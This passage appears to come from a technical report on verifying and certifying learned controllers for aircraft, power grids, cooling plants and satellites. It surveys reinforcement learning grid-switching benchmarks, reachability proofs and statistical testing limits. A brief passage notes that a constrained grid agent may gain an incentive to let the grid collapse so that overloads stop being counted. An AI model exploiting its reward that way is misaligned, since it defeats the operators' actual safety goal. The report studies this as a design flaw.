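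Correct interventions can have side effects as well. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) examined a filter that limits how fast an aircraft pitches. It kept the pitch rate within limits, but whenever it was active, the control loop lost all of its gain and phase margins. These margins measure how much stronger or later the aircraft's response could become before the loop becomes unstable. A fault that changed the response while the filter was active could therefore make the aircraft unstable.

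### States with no safe action

Sometimes no available action satisfies the filter's rule. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for this in advance when the machine's equations are linear. The filter of Daş and colleagues can also be left with no permitted action, because its extra margins may rule out everything the actuators can do. It then switches to the backup controller, which the designer must already have shown to be safe for every value in the assumed range.

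If the fault is severe enough, no backup controller can keep the plant within its limit. If $b$ falls to 1, full cooling removes only 5 degrees per step while the equipment adds 6. Starting from 90 degrees, the plant reaches its limit after ten steps and exceeds it on the eleventh, even if the filter applies full cooling throughout. The only remedy is an action that the filter does not control, such as shutting down some of the computers. Reducing the equipment's heat from 6 degrees per step to 5 would be just enough to hold the temperature steady.

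## Keeping a power grid running after a line is lost

A power grid that loses a line can often keep supplying everyone, because the remaining lines may together have enough spare capacity to carry the power. But electricity does not automatically flow to the lines with spare capacity. Operators can redirect it by switching connections at substations, where lines, generators and customers meet. Researchers have trained agents to choose which connections to switch.

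### How one lost line overloads the next

Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. For lines running side by side between two substations, a common approximation is

$$F_i = T\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

where $F_i$ is the flow on line $i$, $T$ is the total power sent, and $b_i$ measures how easily the line carries power. When a line drops out, its $b$ leaves the sum and the flow on every other line rises.

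In an invented example, a western substation sends 270 megawatts (MW) to an eastern one over lines A, B and C. Each line can safely carry 150 MW. Lines A and C carry power twice as easily as B, so $b$ is 2 for A and C and 1 for B. Two generators in the west supply 140 and 130 MW.

| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 108 MW | 54 MW | 108 MW |
| C is lost | 180 MW | 90 MW | – |
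| A then trips as well | – | 270 MW | – |
| C is lost and the operator splits the western substation | 140 MW | 130 MW | – |

Losing C pushes A to 120% of its limit. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), an overloaded line can overheat and sag dangerously close to the ground, so operators or automatic equipment often disconnect it to prevent lasting damage. Disconnecting A puts all 270 MW on B. B then trips too, and the east loses its supply in what engineers call a cascading failure.

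To prevent cascades, transmission operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails. The example grid breaks this rule even with all lines in service and none above 72% of its limit. To comply without switching, the operator must cap the transfer at 225 MW, so that losing A or C would leave the other carrying exactly 150 MW. The three lines could carry 375 MW if all of them stayed in service.

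After losing line C, the operator could pay generators in the west to produce 45 MW less and generators in the east to produce 45 MW more. This is called redispatch, and it can be expensive. The operator could instead split the western substation, where equipment connects to one of two busbars, which are large shared conductors. If the 140 MW generator and line A are on one busbar, and the other generator and line B are on the second, both lines stay within their limits and no generator has to change its output, but each of the two generators then depends on a single line.

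*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes such changes as virtually free because they only involve operating a switch remotely. It adds that engineers disagree about how often a component can switch without wearing out, which matters if an agent switches far more often than a person would.

### Too many ways to connect a substation

A substation with four lines, two generators and one customer has seven items to place on two busbars, which gives $2^7 = 128$ arrangements. Half of them are mirror images of the other half. The formula that Marchesini and colleagues use also removes unusable arrangements, such as those that leave a generator without a line:

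$$N = 2^{n-1} - 2^{m} - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $m$ is the number of generators and customers among them. For this substation, $N = 64 - 8 - 1 = 55$. Each additional item roughly doubles the number of configurations, and a single substation in the larger test grids can have more than 65,000.

A test grid with 36 substations offers 66,978 switching actions at each step, which gives about 4.5 billion possible sequences of two actions. Van der Sar and colleagues note that conventional optimisation methods work poorly at this scale. Many take too long, consider only a few substations, ignore voltage or plan for a single moment. A trained agent can choose an action in a few milliseconds, but the action may not be a good one.

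### The competitions and their simulator

In 2019 RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The competitions ran until 2023, and the grid used in them grew from 14 substations to 118. The organisers gradually added planned maintenance, batteries, more renewable power and an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

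Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. The agent receives data on how much power each generator produces and each customer uses, how heavily loaded each line is, and how the substations are connected. It also receives the maintenance schedule and a list of equipment that cannot be switched again yet. It can change the connections within a substation, connect or disconnect a line, change the output of generators, and charge or discharge batteries. By default it can change only one substation and one line per step.

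If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it for at least ten steps. The episode ends when part of the grid becomes isolated or a generator or customer loses its connection. The simulator controls voltage and balances supply with demand, so agents trained in it do not learn to do either.

The 2021 competition also tested whether agents could signal that they needed help. An agent earned points for raising an alarm shortly before a failure, and more if it identified the right area of the grid. A limited "attention budget" discouraged constant alarms.

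Reinforcement learning had a mixed record in these contests. The 2022 winner combined a neural network with a search through possible future actions. The runner-up searched a list of 314 actions by brute force, after its team tried reinforcement learning and got no better results. The third-placed agent used no learning. Most successful teams added hand-written rules. In every solution that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed from after the first competition, the agent stayed inactive until a line came close to its limit.

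### Surviving for a month

Marchesini and colleagues worked with staff from the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz (Germany) and National Grid ESO (Britain) to turn the simulator into a standard set of 39 tasks. The agent switches connections in 32 of the tasks and adjusts generators and batteries in the other seven. An episode lasts about 8,000 steps, or four simulated weeks. The reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and operating costs.

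The researchers tested each agent alone and with two rules based on operators' practice. The idle rule takes no action while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses those periods to return substations to their original arrangement, one at a time. The table gives the average share of the month that PPO agents kept the grid running, with the set of possible actions cut to 50.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
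|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with line attacks | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no attacks | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with attacks and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules helped other algorithms too. On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised DQN's survival from 7% to 86%. But the best survival on the larger grids was only 29%, which means a blackout after about eight days on average. Training stopped after 48 hours, so longer runs might have done better. The rules took extra computing, so the agents with rules had fewer training steps in that time, which makes their advantage more convincing.

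Marchesini and colleagues also trained PPO on the smallest grid with the task set up as a constrained MDP. One version limited blackouts and isolated areas, and the other limited the number of line overloads over the month. The constrained agents struggled to keep the grid running and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones. The researchers suspect that the limits made the problem harder to learn.

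The overload limit may also have given the agent an incentive to let the grid collapse, because overloads are no longer counted after a collapse. Running costs similarly stopped when a bearing failed in the Hitachi experiment. This incentive could help explain the short survival, but not the extra overloads. The paper also gives inconsistent values for the two limits, so it is unclear how strict each one was.

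Constraints worked better in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, based on soft actor-critic, learns to estimate reward separately from the harm caused by overloads and unsafe voltages. A language model reviews poor decisions in the agent's stored experience and proposes better switching actions, which the simulator checks before the agent learns from them. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, this agent kept the grid running longer and with less harm than versions without the language model. Training discourages the agent from violating the constraints, but it has no shield to block unsafe actions.

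### What simple rules add

Van der Sar and colleagues tested many common design choices on the 14-substation grid. Their standard PPO agent, which combined learning with two rules, completed 78.6% of its month-long episodes. One rule let the agent act only when a line passed 95% of its limit, and the other reconnected lines that had tripped. The table shows the agent's completion rate after changes to this design.

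| Agent | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| No action at all | 0% |
| Standard PPO | 78.6% |
| PPO that acts above 80% loading | 13.0% |
| PPO that acts above 99% loading | 92.6% |
| PPO that restores the original connections when the grid is safe | 88.8% |
| PPO that sees only line loadings | 92.8% |
| PPO with the best settings combined | 94.0% |
| Greedy search | 100% |

The greedy search involves no learning. When a line passes 95% of its limit, the search simulates every available switching action one step ahead and picks the one that gives the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line. It took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for PPO. The combined agent's 94% may be slightly too high, because its settings were chosen using the same scenarios on which it was scored.

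Acting late worked well because an agent that intervenes less often has fewer chances to disturb a stable grid. Its success also shows how far this test is from the N-1 rule. In the three-line example, the grid is already insecure when its busiest line is at 72%, but an agent that waits for 99% would do nothing until line C had failed and line A was overloaded.

When an opponent disconnected lines, by contrast, no agent completed an episode. The standard greedy search survived 9.0% of the month, or about two and a half days, and the best combined PPO agent survived 8.6%. Automatically reconnecting lines helped much more than it had without the opponent. For one PPO agent trained without that rule, adding it at test time raised survival from 2.4% to 4.8%.

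These attacks may have been too harsh to test the agents fairly. Van der Sar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this small grid is almost impossible to operate after losing certain lines. Even a perfect agent would fail in that case, so a low score would be weak evidence of poor decisions.

### Rewarding survival alone

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tests an agent that looks several actions ahead. Its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. When the load on a line passes 98% of its limit, the agent runs up to 250 simulations of possible switching sequences, simulating the promising sequences more often. A neural network learns from the sequence that keeps the grid running longest.

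The researchers trained this agent with different rewards on the 14-substation grid. The table gives its best average survival for four of them.

| Reward | Steps survived, out of 8,064 |
|---|---|
| 1 for each step the grid operates, 0 if it fails or the action is illegal | 7,937 |
| Low line loading and few disconnected lines | 7,486 |
| Low energy losses | 6,705 |
| Weighted mix of costs, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the original connections | 4,484 |

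The yes-or-no reward performed best, with 98.4% survival. Zetto and colleagues suggest that it suits the search because the search also selects the sequence that keeps the grid running longest. A mixed reward might make the agent abandon a sequence that loads a line heavily for a few minutes but saves the grid.

This advantage may not carry over to other algorithms. When van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO with six different rewards, completion rates ranged only from 71.6% to 81.0%. A constant reward for each step did about as well as their standard reward, which was based on spare line capacity.

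Rewarding survival avoids the flaw in the bearing formula, because the agent earns nothing more after the grid fails. But a grid with several overloaded lines earns the same reward as one with plenty of spare capacity, as long as both keep running. The reward also ignores energy losses and wear on the switches. An operator who cared about these would need to add separate limits or accept a more complicated reward.

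Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient". Without extra rules, DQN survived 1.1% of the month and PPO 40.3%. Their own agent relied on the 98% threshold, reconnected lines automatically and restored the original connections when all lines were below 75%. They did not test the agent with all these rules removed, so it is unclear how much each rule contributed.

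The search also needed little help from the trained neural network. It survived 7,220 steps without the network's guidance and 7,250 with it, and reached its peak with less training. The survey's greedy search got a perfect score, which is further evidence that simulating the options matters more than learning a policy on this small grid. The full agent needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best PPO agent in the study.

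### Predicting which switches are worth considering

Searching gets harder as the grid grows. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the busiest line would be after each possible switch. Their agent keeps only the options with the lowest predictions, then combines those predictions with its own preferences:

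$$\text{score}(a) = \ell(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat{\rho}(a)$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the policy's own score for action $a$, $\hat{\rho}(a)$ is the predicted loading, and $\beta/\tau$ sets how much weight the prediction gets. Actions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.

Each test episode lasted a week, or 2,017 steps. The last column gives the decision time of the strongest competitor, which was greedy search on the two smaller grids. On the largest grid, it was LJN, an agent adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition.

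| Grid | Options kept | Steps survived by PPO | Steps survived by the new method | Time per step | Competitor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 64 of 209 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 512 of 66,978 | 1,391 | 1,774 | 0.9 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 512 of 73,357 | 113 | 435 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the 36-substation grid, the method earned 94.6% of the greedy search's reward and ran about 200 times faster. On the largest grid, it survived for about 36 hours, nearly four times as long as PPO, but LJN survived for about 60 hours (718 steps). Dogoulis and Cordy think LJN did better partly because the opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, while their method made only one change per step. Each result comes from only five test episodes.

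Saving 49 milliseconds makes no practical difference when the next decision is five minutes away. Speed would matter more if the agent had to follow the N-1 rule, because checking all 73,357 options on the largest grid against the loss of each of its 186 lines would take about 13.6 million power-flow calculations. A fast prediction could reduce the number of options to check, but the current version predicts loading only for the next step and does not predict what would happen if another line failed.

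### How far grid operators have gone

Grid operators already change connections to relieve congestion. On 19 August 2026, US regulators approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, to do this (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP 'topology optimization' plan for cutting grid congestion*). The neighbouring Midcontinent Independent System Operator had saved nearly $100 million that year with a similar approach. These savings support the case for switching, but they are not evidence that a learned agent can choose the switches safely.

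Marchesini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that grid operators still change connections manually, based on what has worked before. According to Zhang and colleagues, operators mostly switch whole lines and make less use of the more complicated changes inside substations that many of the trained agents rely on.

Interest in AI is growing, mainly as a way to help operators. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. In October 2026 PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its work. PJM's own account, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), describes a keynote in which a board member called for "responsible optimism". The summit was for exchanging ideas, a much earlier stage than a trial in a control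 room.

Accounts from grid operators of a reinforcement learning agent switching a live transmission grid are hard to find. Operators have most clearly contributed to this research by helping to build the simulator and the test tasks.

The tasks would need to be more realistic before good scores could justify automatic control. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real grids can have thousands of busbars, and that operators cannot connect every item to every busbar. Operators also try to prevent overheating at all costs, whereas the simulator lets a line overload briefly and then disconnects it. A realistic test would check every possible single failure, not only the few that an opponent picks.

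An advisory tool would have to meet a less strict standard, because an operator could check each suggestion with existing N-1 software before acting on it. Operators often have time for this check. In the benchmark, a line can stay overloaded for two five-minute steps before the simulator disconnects it.

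## Testing and proving what a learned controller will do

A grid operator can check an agent's suggestion before switching anything. Nobody can check each command that a policy sends to a drone a hundred times a second, so engineers have to establish beforehand how the policy will behave. They face three separate questions:

1. Does the policy meet its specification in a model of the machine?
2. Does the model describe the real machine?
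3. Does the specification cover the faults that matter?

A mathematical proof can settle only the first. The second requires measurements from the real machine, and the third requires engineering judgement about what can break.

### Proving a controller safe in a model

Formal verification checks a controller from every starting point in a chosen range, while a simulation shows what happens from only one. In the usual method, reachability analysis, a program calculates the range of outputs the controller's neural network can produce for a range of inputs. It then applies the machine's equations to find every state the machine could reach next, and repeats both calculations from there. If none of these states is unsafe, the controller is safe in the model.

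Take the cooling plant from the discussion of safety filters, where the equipment adds 6 degrees per step, each unit of cooling $u$ removes $b$ degrees (2 in a healthy plant) and the temperature $T$ must not exceed 100. Suppose a network with two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, sets the cooling:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ T-88), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ T-98), \qquad u = 0.5\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$$

For starting temperatures from 90 to 100, $h_1$ lies between 2 and 12 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. The smallest $h_1$ and largest $h_2$ give the lowest possible output, $1 - 1 = 0$. The largest $h_1$ and smallest $h_2$ give the highest, 6. The next temperature therefore lies between $90 + 6 - 12 = 84$ and $100 + 6 - 0 = 106$, and the proof fails.

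The plant is in fact safe, because the real next temperature is always between 94 and 96. The bounds are too wide because the calculation treats each range separately. It allows a hot plant to receive no cooling, which the network would never do. Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces removes most of this error:

| Temperature now | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Cooling | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
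| 90 to 92 | 2 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 92 to 96 |
| 92 to 94 | 4 to 6 | 0 | 2 to 3 | 92 to 96 |
| 94 to 96 | 6 to 8 | 0 | 3 to 4 | 92 to 96 |
| 96 to 98 | 8 to 10 | 0 | 4 to 5 | 92 to 96 |
| 98 to 100 | 10 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 | 92 to 98 |

Every temperature from 90 to 100 leads to a temperature between 92 and 98, which is inside the starting range. The same argument can be repeated, so this one calculation proves that the plant stays safe at every later step.

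The proof can cover a fault if the designer enters it as a range. If $b$ may be anywhere from 1.5 to 2, the hottest piece leads to at most $106 - 1.5 \times 4 = 100$ and the others to at most 98. The plant therefore stays within its limit after losing up to a quarter of its cooling power, even if the loss is sudden.

The other two questions remain open. If the real cooler responds one step late, the model is wrong, and a plant that starts at 96 degrees can reach 102 before any cooling takes effect. If the temperature sensor sticks at 90, the network applies 1 unit of cooling, and a healthy plant that starts at 90 passes its limit on the third step. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover a stuck sensor.

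Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of measurements grows. Five pieces are enough for one temperature, but ten measurements split into five pieces each would give nearly 10 million combinations.

### Repairing a controller that fails the proof

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the policy, but retraining may introduce new problems elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more targeted method. Its controllers divide the possible states into small cells and apply one fixed action in each, so the verifier can look up the exact action for a cell instead of estimating a range.

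Preventing a crash often requires changing an action earlier than the last one, because a car approaching an obstacle may by then be going too fast to stop. The repair program, ReachECO, works backwards from the possible crash until it finds a step at which different actions would keep every reachable state safe. Repairs for different crashes may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of changes that satisfies them all. The program then verifies the altered controller again. The controller behaves exactly as before outside the changed cells.

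| Task | Controllers that passed | Cells changed | Time for repair and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a car from hitting the one ahead | 5 of 5 | About 13% on average | About 19 seconds |
| Dock a spacecraft | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steer a car past two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

The proof for the first task covers all future time, and the docking proof covers the time until the spacecraft docks. Before repair, the worst docking controller was safe in only 76% of simulated runs that started in the region the proof covers. For the first task, the researchers also retrained the original controllers with a reward for safe behaviour, but none was safe in every test.

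The obstacle task shows how verification differs from testing. The original controller completed 1,000 random simulated runs without a collision, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the cells that ReachECO changed covered states that the simulated runs almost never reached. Kresse and colleagues note that the 1,000 runs may have missed a rare collision, or the verifier's bounds may have been too wide, as in the first attempt with the cooling plant.

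All three tasks have few state variables, and the first has only two, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The researchers say that handling larger systems is the most important remaining challenge. They also assumed that the equations of motion were known and that nothing had broken, so the tests show that repair can work on small models of machines without faults.

### What a clean test record proves

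Testing needs no access to the network's inner workings and works on systems too large to verify. Its weakness is the number of trials it requires. If a controller fails in each independent trial with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

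After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After the 1,000 clean runs in the obstacle task, it could still be as high as about 0.3%, so those runs don't rule out the collision that the verifier flagged as possible. The approximation is too rough for very small samples, where the exact formula is better. For MAVEN's six successful flights with a weakened rotor, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

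The same rule works for hours of operation. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) states that demonstrating a failure rate below $10^{-x}$ per hour takes $3 \times 10^x$ failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or $4.6 \times 10^x$ at 99%. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives one failure in a billion flight hours as an example of a target for flight control. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. For the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, the requirement was one failure in 1,000 demands, which takes only about 3,000 failure-free tests to demonstrate.

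Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion for a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they expected a test to take 114 years to produce one failure.

Fast simulators change part of this argument. MAVEN's simulator simulated more than two years of flight in 53 minutes on one workstation. At that speed, 1,000 workstations could simulate three billion hours in less than a week. But the result would apply only to the simulator, and engineers would still need evidence that its errors matter less than once in a billion.

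According to Ladkin, the statistics also require that the test conditions match future use exactly, that the chance of failure stay constant, and that the testers detect every failure. Hidden influences can also invalidate the result. In one case he describes, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it stopped working as intended soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

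### Searching for rare failures

Most runs in random testing are uneventful, so testers can instead use a search program to look for conditions that make the controller fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

Reinforcement learning can help with the second task. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing, in which an agent learns to choose disturbances that make the system fail. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance, so the agent can favour plausible failures over bizarre ones.

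Such a search does not give a failure rate by itself, because the program deliberately picks dangerous conditions. If 300 of its 1,000 runs crash, the real crash rate is not 30%. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the real probability of the conditions in that run, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability with which the tester chose them.

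Suppose a motor fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and the tester simulates it on 500 of 1,000 flights. If 300 of those 500 flights crash and none of the healthy ones do, each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, the real fault rate divided by the simulated one. The estimated crash rate is $300 \times 0.0002/1{,}000$, or 0.006%.

The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed fault rate. If the motor fails ten times as often as assumed, the crash rate from this fault is also ten times higher. The healthy flights add more uncertainty. By the 3/n rule, 500 healthy flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.6%, which is 100 times the estimate. A search that concentrates on one danger can therefore produce a precise-looking figure and still miss most of the risk.

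*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines the three tasks by estimating how failures are distributed across the possible conditions, which also yields examples of failures and the most likely failure.

### Clearing the Citation controller for flight

The online controller that flew on the Cessna Citation went through several kinds of test first. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describe the process. The team wrote 15 specifications, then worked through these steps:

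1. They tested the design in a detailed simulation of the aircraft.
2. They converted it to the C code that would run in flight and checked that it behaved the same way.
3. They connected it to the parked aircraft, checked the sensor readings and sent dummy commands to the actuators.
4. They flew it while engineers monitored live data.

They had also planned to run the flight software against a real-time simulation of the aircraft before flying, but could not because the aircraft model was not available in the required form.

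The simulations covered three airspeeds from 85 to 105 metres per second. The controller's accuracy varied with speed, so the team adjusted the weight on tracking error to suit the flight conditions. They also varied that weight and the discount factor by 10% in each direction, and the forgetting factor by 1%. Performance changed smoothly, which suggests that a slightly wrong setting would not cause a sudden loss of control.

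A search program then looked for the combination of errors in the aircraft model that made the controller track worst, and the team retuned the controller for that case. The errors included shifts of up to 5 centimetres in the centre of gravity and changes of up to 10% in the effect of the control surfaces. These are ordinary uncertainties about a healthy aircraft, whereas control surfaces lost 70% to 90% of their effect in the simulated fault studies on the Citation.

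The team checked 11 of the 15 specifications. They left out performance in wind and turbulence, the detailed quality of the response, handling for pilots, and tolerance of an engine failure. The tests therefore supported short research flights in suitable conditions but provided no evidence about engine failures.

In further flights in December 2023, the crew moved the flaps or landing gear while the controller was running and learning, which the earlier flights had not tested. The controller met the specification in four of six trials. Both failures came in the only trials that extended the flaps to 40 degrees. Extending flaps is a planned change and happens in stages, so these trials are still easier than a sudden fault.

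### A learned controller in orbit

The clearest test of a policy trained wholly in simulation took place on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. The University of Würzburg announced in *World Premiere in Space* (2025) that the policy turned the satellite from one orientation to another on 30 October 2025. It used three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by spinning up in the other. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit.

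The researchers trained the policy with a variant of PPO and randomised the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis. The real satellite differed from the simulator in ways they had not modelled:

- After being switched on, each wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay varied from wheel to wheel.
- Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding for several seconds.
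- The measured wheel speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

The satellite was also more magnetic than expected, and the team could use only one of the two sets of magnetic coils meant to cancel its magnetism. The simulator had included a cancellation error of up to 25%, which was enough to cover the loss of the other set.

The policy still worked on the real satellite without further training. After the first manoeuvre, the researchers retrained it in simulation to respect tighter speed limits. The new version then completed sequences of seven and six manoeuvres, coming within 1 degree of its target on every axis each time. The simulator predicted the final accuracy well but badly underestimated the settling time, which averaged 66 seconds in the sequence of seven, compared with 34 in simulation.

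The satellite's standard controller met the same 1-degree target in only five of its 13 manoeuvres. But its designers had built it for a mission that tolerated errors of 17 degrees or more, so a better-tuned conventional controller might have matched the policy. The accuracy figures come from the satellite's own gyroscopes, with no external reference to check them.

A separate program called the Safety Cage limited the wheels' speed and torque. If the InnoCube satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second on any axis, the program would switch the policy off and leave the satellite idle. This was a safe fallback because InnoCube collects enough solar power even while tumbling. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test whether it would work in an emergency.

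Nobody introduced a fault on purpose, but the unresponsive wheels resembled brief actuator faults. In one manoeuvre, a stalled wheel delayed the satellite, which took 132 seconds to settle, but the policy recovered once the wheel responded again. This is encouraging evidence that the policy can handle short interruptions, but it does not show what would happen if a wheel failed permanently. Even if each manoeuvre counted as an independent trial, thirteen successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 21%.

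### Turning a policy into readable rules

Engineers can also make a policy easier to inspect through policy distillation, which trains a simpler model to copy a neural network's decisions. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, applied this to a PPO agent that switches connections on the 14-substation test grid. They recorded the agent's choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, then trained a decision tree with 100 leaves on those choices. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each route through it ends at a leaf, which gives the action to take.

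They tested the controllers on 100 episodes of up to three weeks that had played no part in training.

| Controller | Episodes completed | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 1,584 |
| PPO teacher | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |

The tree outperformed its teacher by this measure, although it chose the teacher's preferred action in only 78.3% of test cases. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always picked the same action in the same state. The teacher was also weak, having trained for only 200,000 steps. A tree that copies a well-trained agent might perform somewhat worse than that agent.

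An auditor can read the tree's rules and challenge them. The tree first checks which busbar a particular piece of equipment is connected to, and most of its decisions lead to one of two substation changes. The researchers found that the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected, whereas the teacher relied on how heavily loaded the lines were. An auditor might therefore ask what the tree would do when the connections are familiar but the loads are unusual. In one test, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

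Because of this difference, the tree is a poor explanation of its teacher, the neural network. The benefit comes from installing the tree itself, since an audit of the tree would not describe the controller in use if the operator installed the network instead.

A readable rule can still be wrong, and the researchers did not formally verify the tree. Its structure would help with verification, because each leaf applies one action to a fixed region of states, much like the cells in ReachECO. Calculating how a whole grid responds would be harder.

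### Why learning in service undermines the evidence

All these methods examine a particular controller, but online learning changes the controller while the machine is running. Suppose an update to the cooling plant's controller lowers the weight on $h_1$ from 0.5 to 0.2. A healthy plant that starts at 90 degrees then warms to 95.2, 98.3 and 100.5, breaking the limit on the third step. The earlier proof is still correct for the old network, but it doesn't cover the updated one.

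Test records lose their value for the same reason. The 3/n rule assumes a constant chance of failure, and each update can change it. Butler and Finelli point out that a system with a varying failure rate needs even more testing, because testers must measure the rate at each point of interest. Littlewood and Wright examine a similar problem in ordinary software: how many failure-free tests engineers should require after fixing a fault. An online controller may change many times a second, which leaves no time to retest it after each change.

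Engineers could instead test the learning process as a whole. Ladkin explains that software with a memory can still meet the statistical conditions if it returns to the same starting state before each run. After each trial, the Citation controller discarded everything it had learned, so each trial could count as one test of the complete process. A controller that kept learning for months would have no such resets.

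Another option is to limit what the controller can learn. For a healthy cooling plant, the five-piece calculation also proves that any weight on $h_1$ between 0.4 and 0.5 is safe, even if the weight changes at every step. A designer could let the controller learn within that range and reject any update outside it. But the limit would block larger changes that an unforeseen fault might require, and coping with such faults is the main reason to use online learning.

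## Safety rules for learned controllers in aircraft, machinery and infrastructure

Even a well-tested controller needs approval before it can fly passengers or protect workers from a machine. As of early December 2026, no published aviation standard provides a way to approve a learned flight controller. The rules for machinery and power grids are more permissive, mostly for designs that keep the learned part separate from the safety functions.

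### What approval normally requires

Conventional certification starts from written requirements. For the controller of an aircraft's elevator, engineers specify how the elevator should move, divide that specification into smaller requirements and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They also list the ways each component can fail and work out what would happen to the aircraft. The authority wants more evidence when the outcome would be worse.

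Factories and process plants take a similar approach under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A continuously operating safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

The link between requirements and code is hardest to maintain for a learned policy. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many aviation standards, explains that a machine produces a trained model's detailed design, so engineers cannot trace that design directly to the aircraft's requirements. Engineers can print out a neural network's weights, but Ribeiro, an aerospace researcher at Delft, points out that its actions result from a combination of very many weights, which is hard for people to understand.

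Failure analysis is also harder for learned policies. An ordinary software error departs from a requirement, but a policy can do exactly what its reward favours and still be wrong, as happened with DQN and the six bearings.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance", which the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning defines as planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the trained model meets its requirements and handles new data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists some of what EASA expects, including evidence of stable behaviour in unusual conditions and measurable limits on how much worse the model may do on new data.

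Much of this guidance assumes a data set that an assessor can inspect. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so an assessor would need to know whether the simulator contains realistic faults in realistic proportions. The assessor would also need to scrutinize the reward function as closely as the labels in an ordinary data set.

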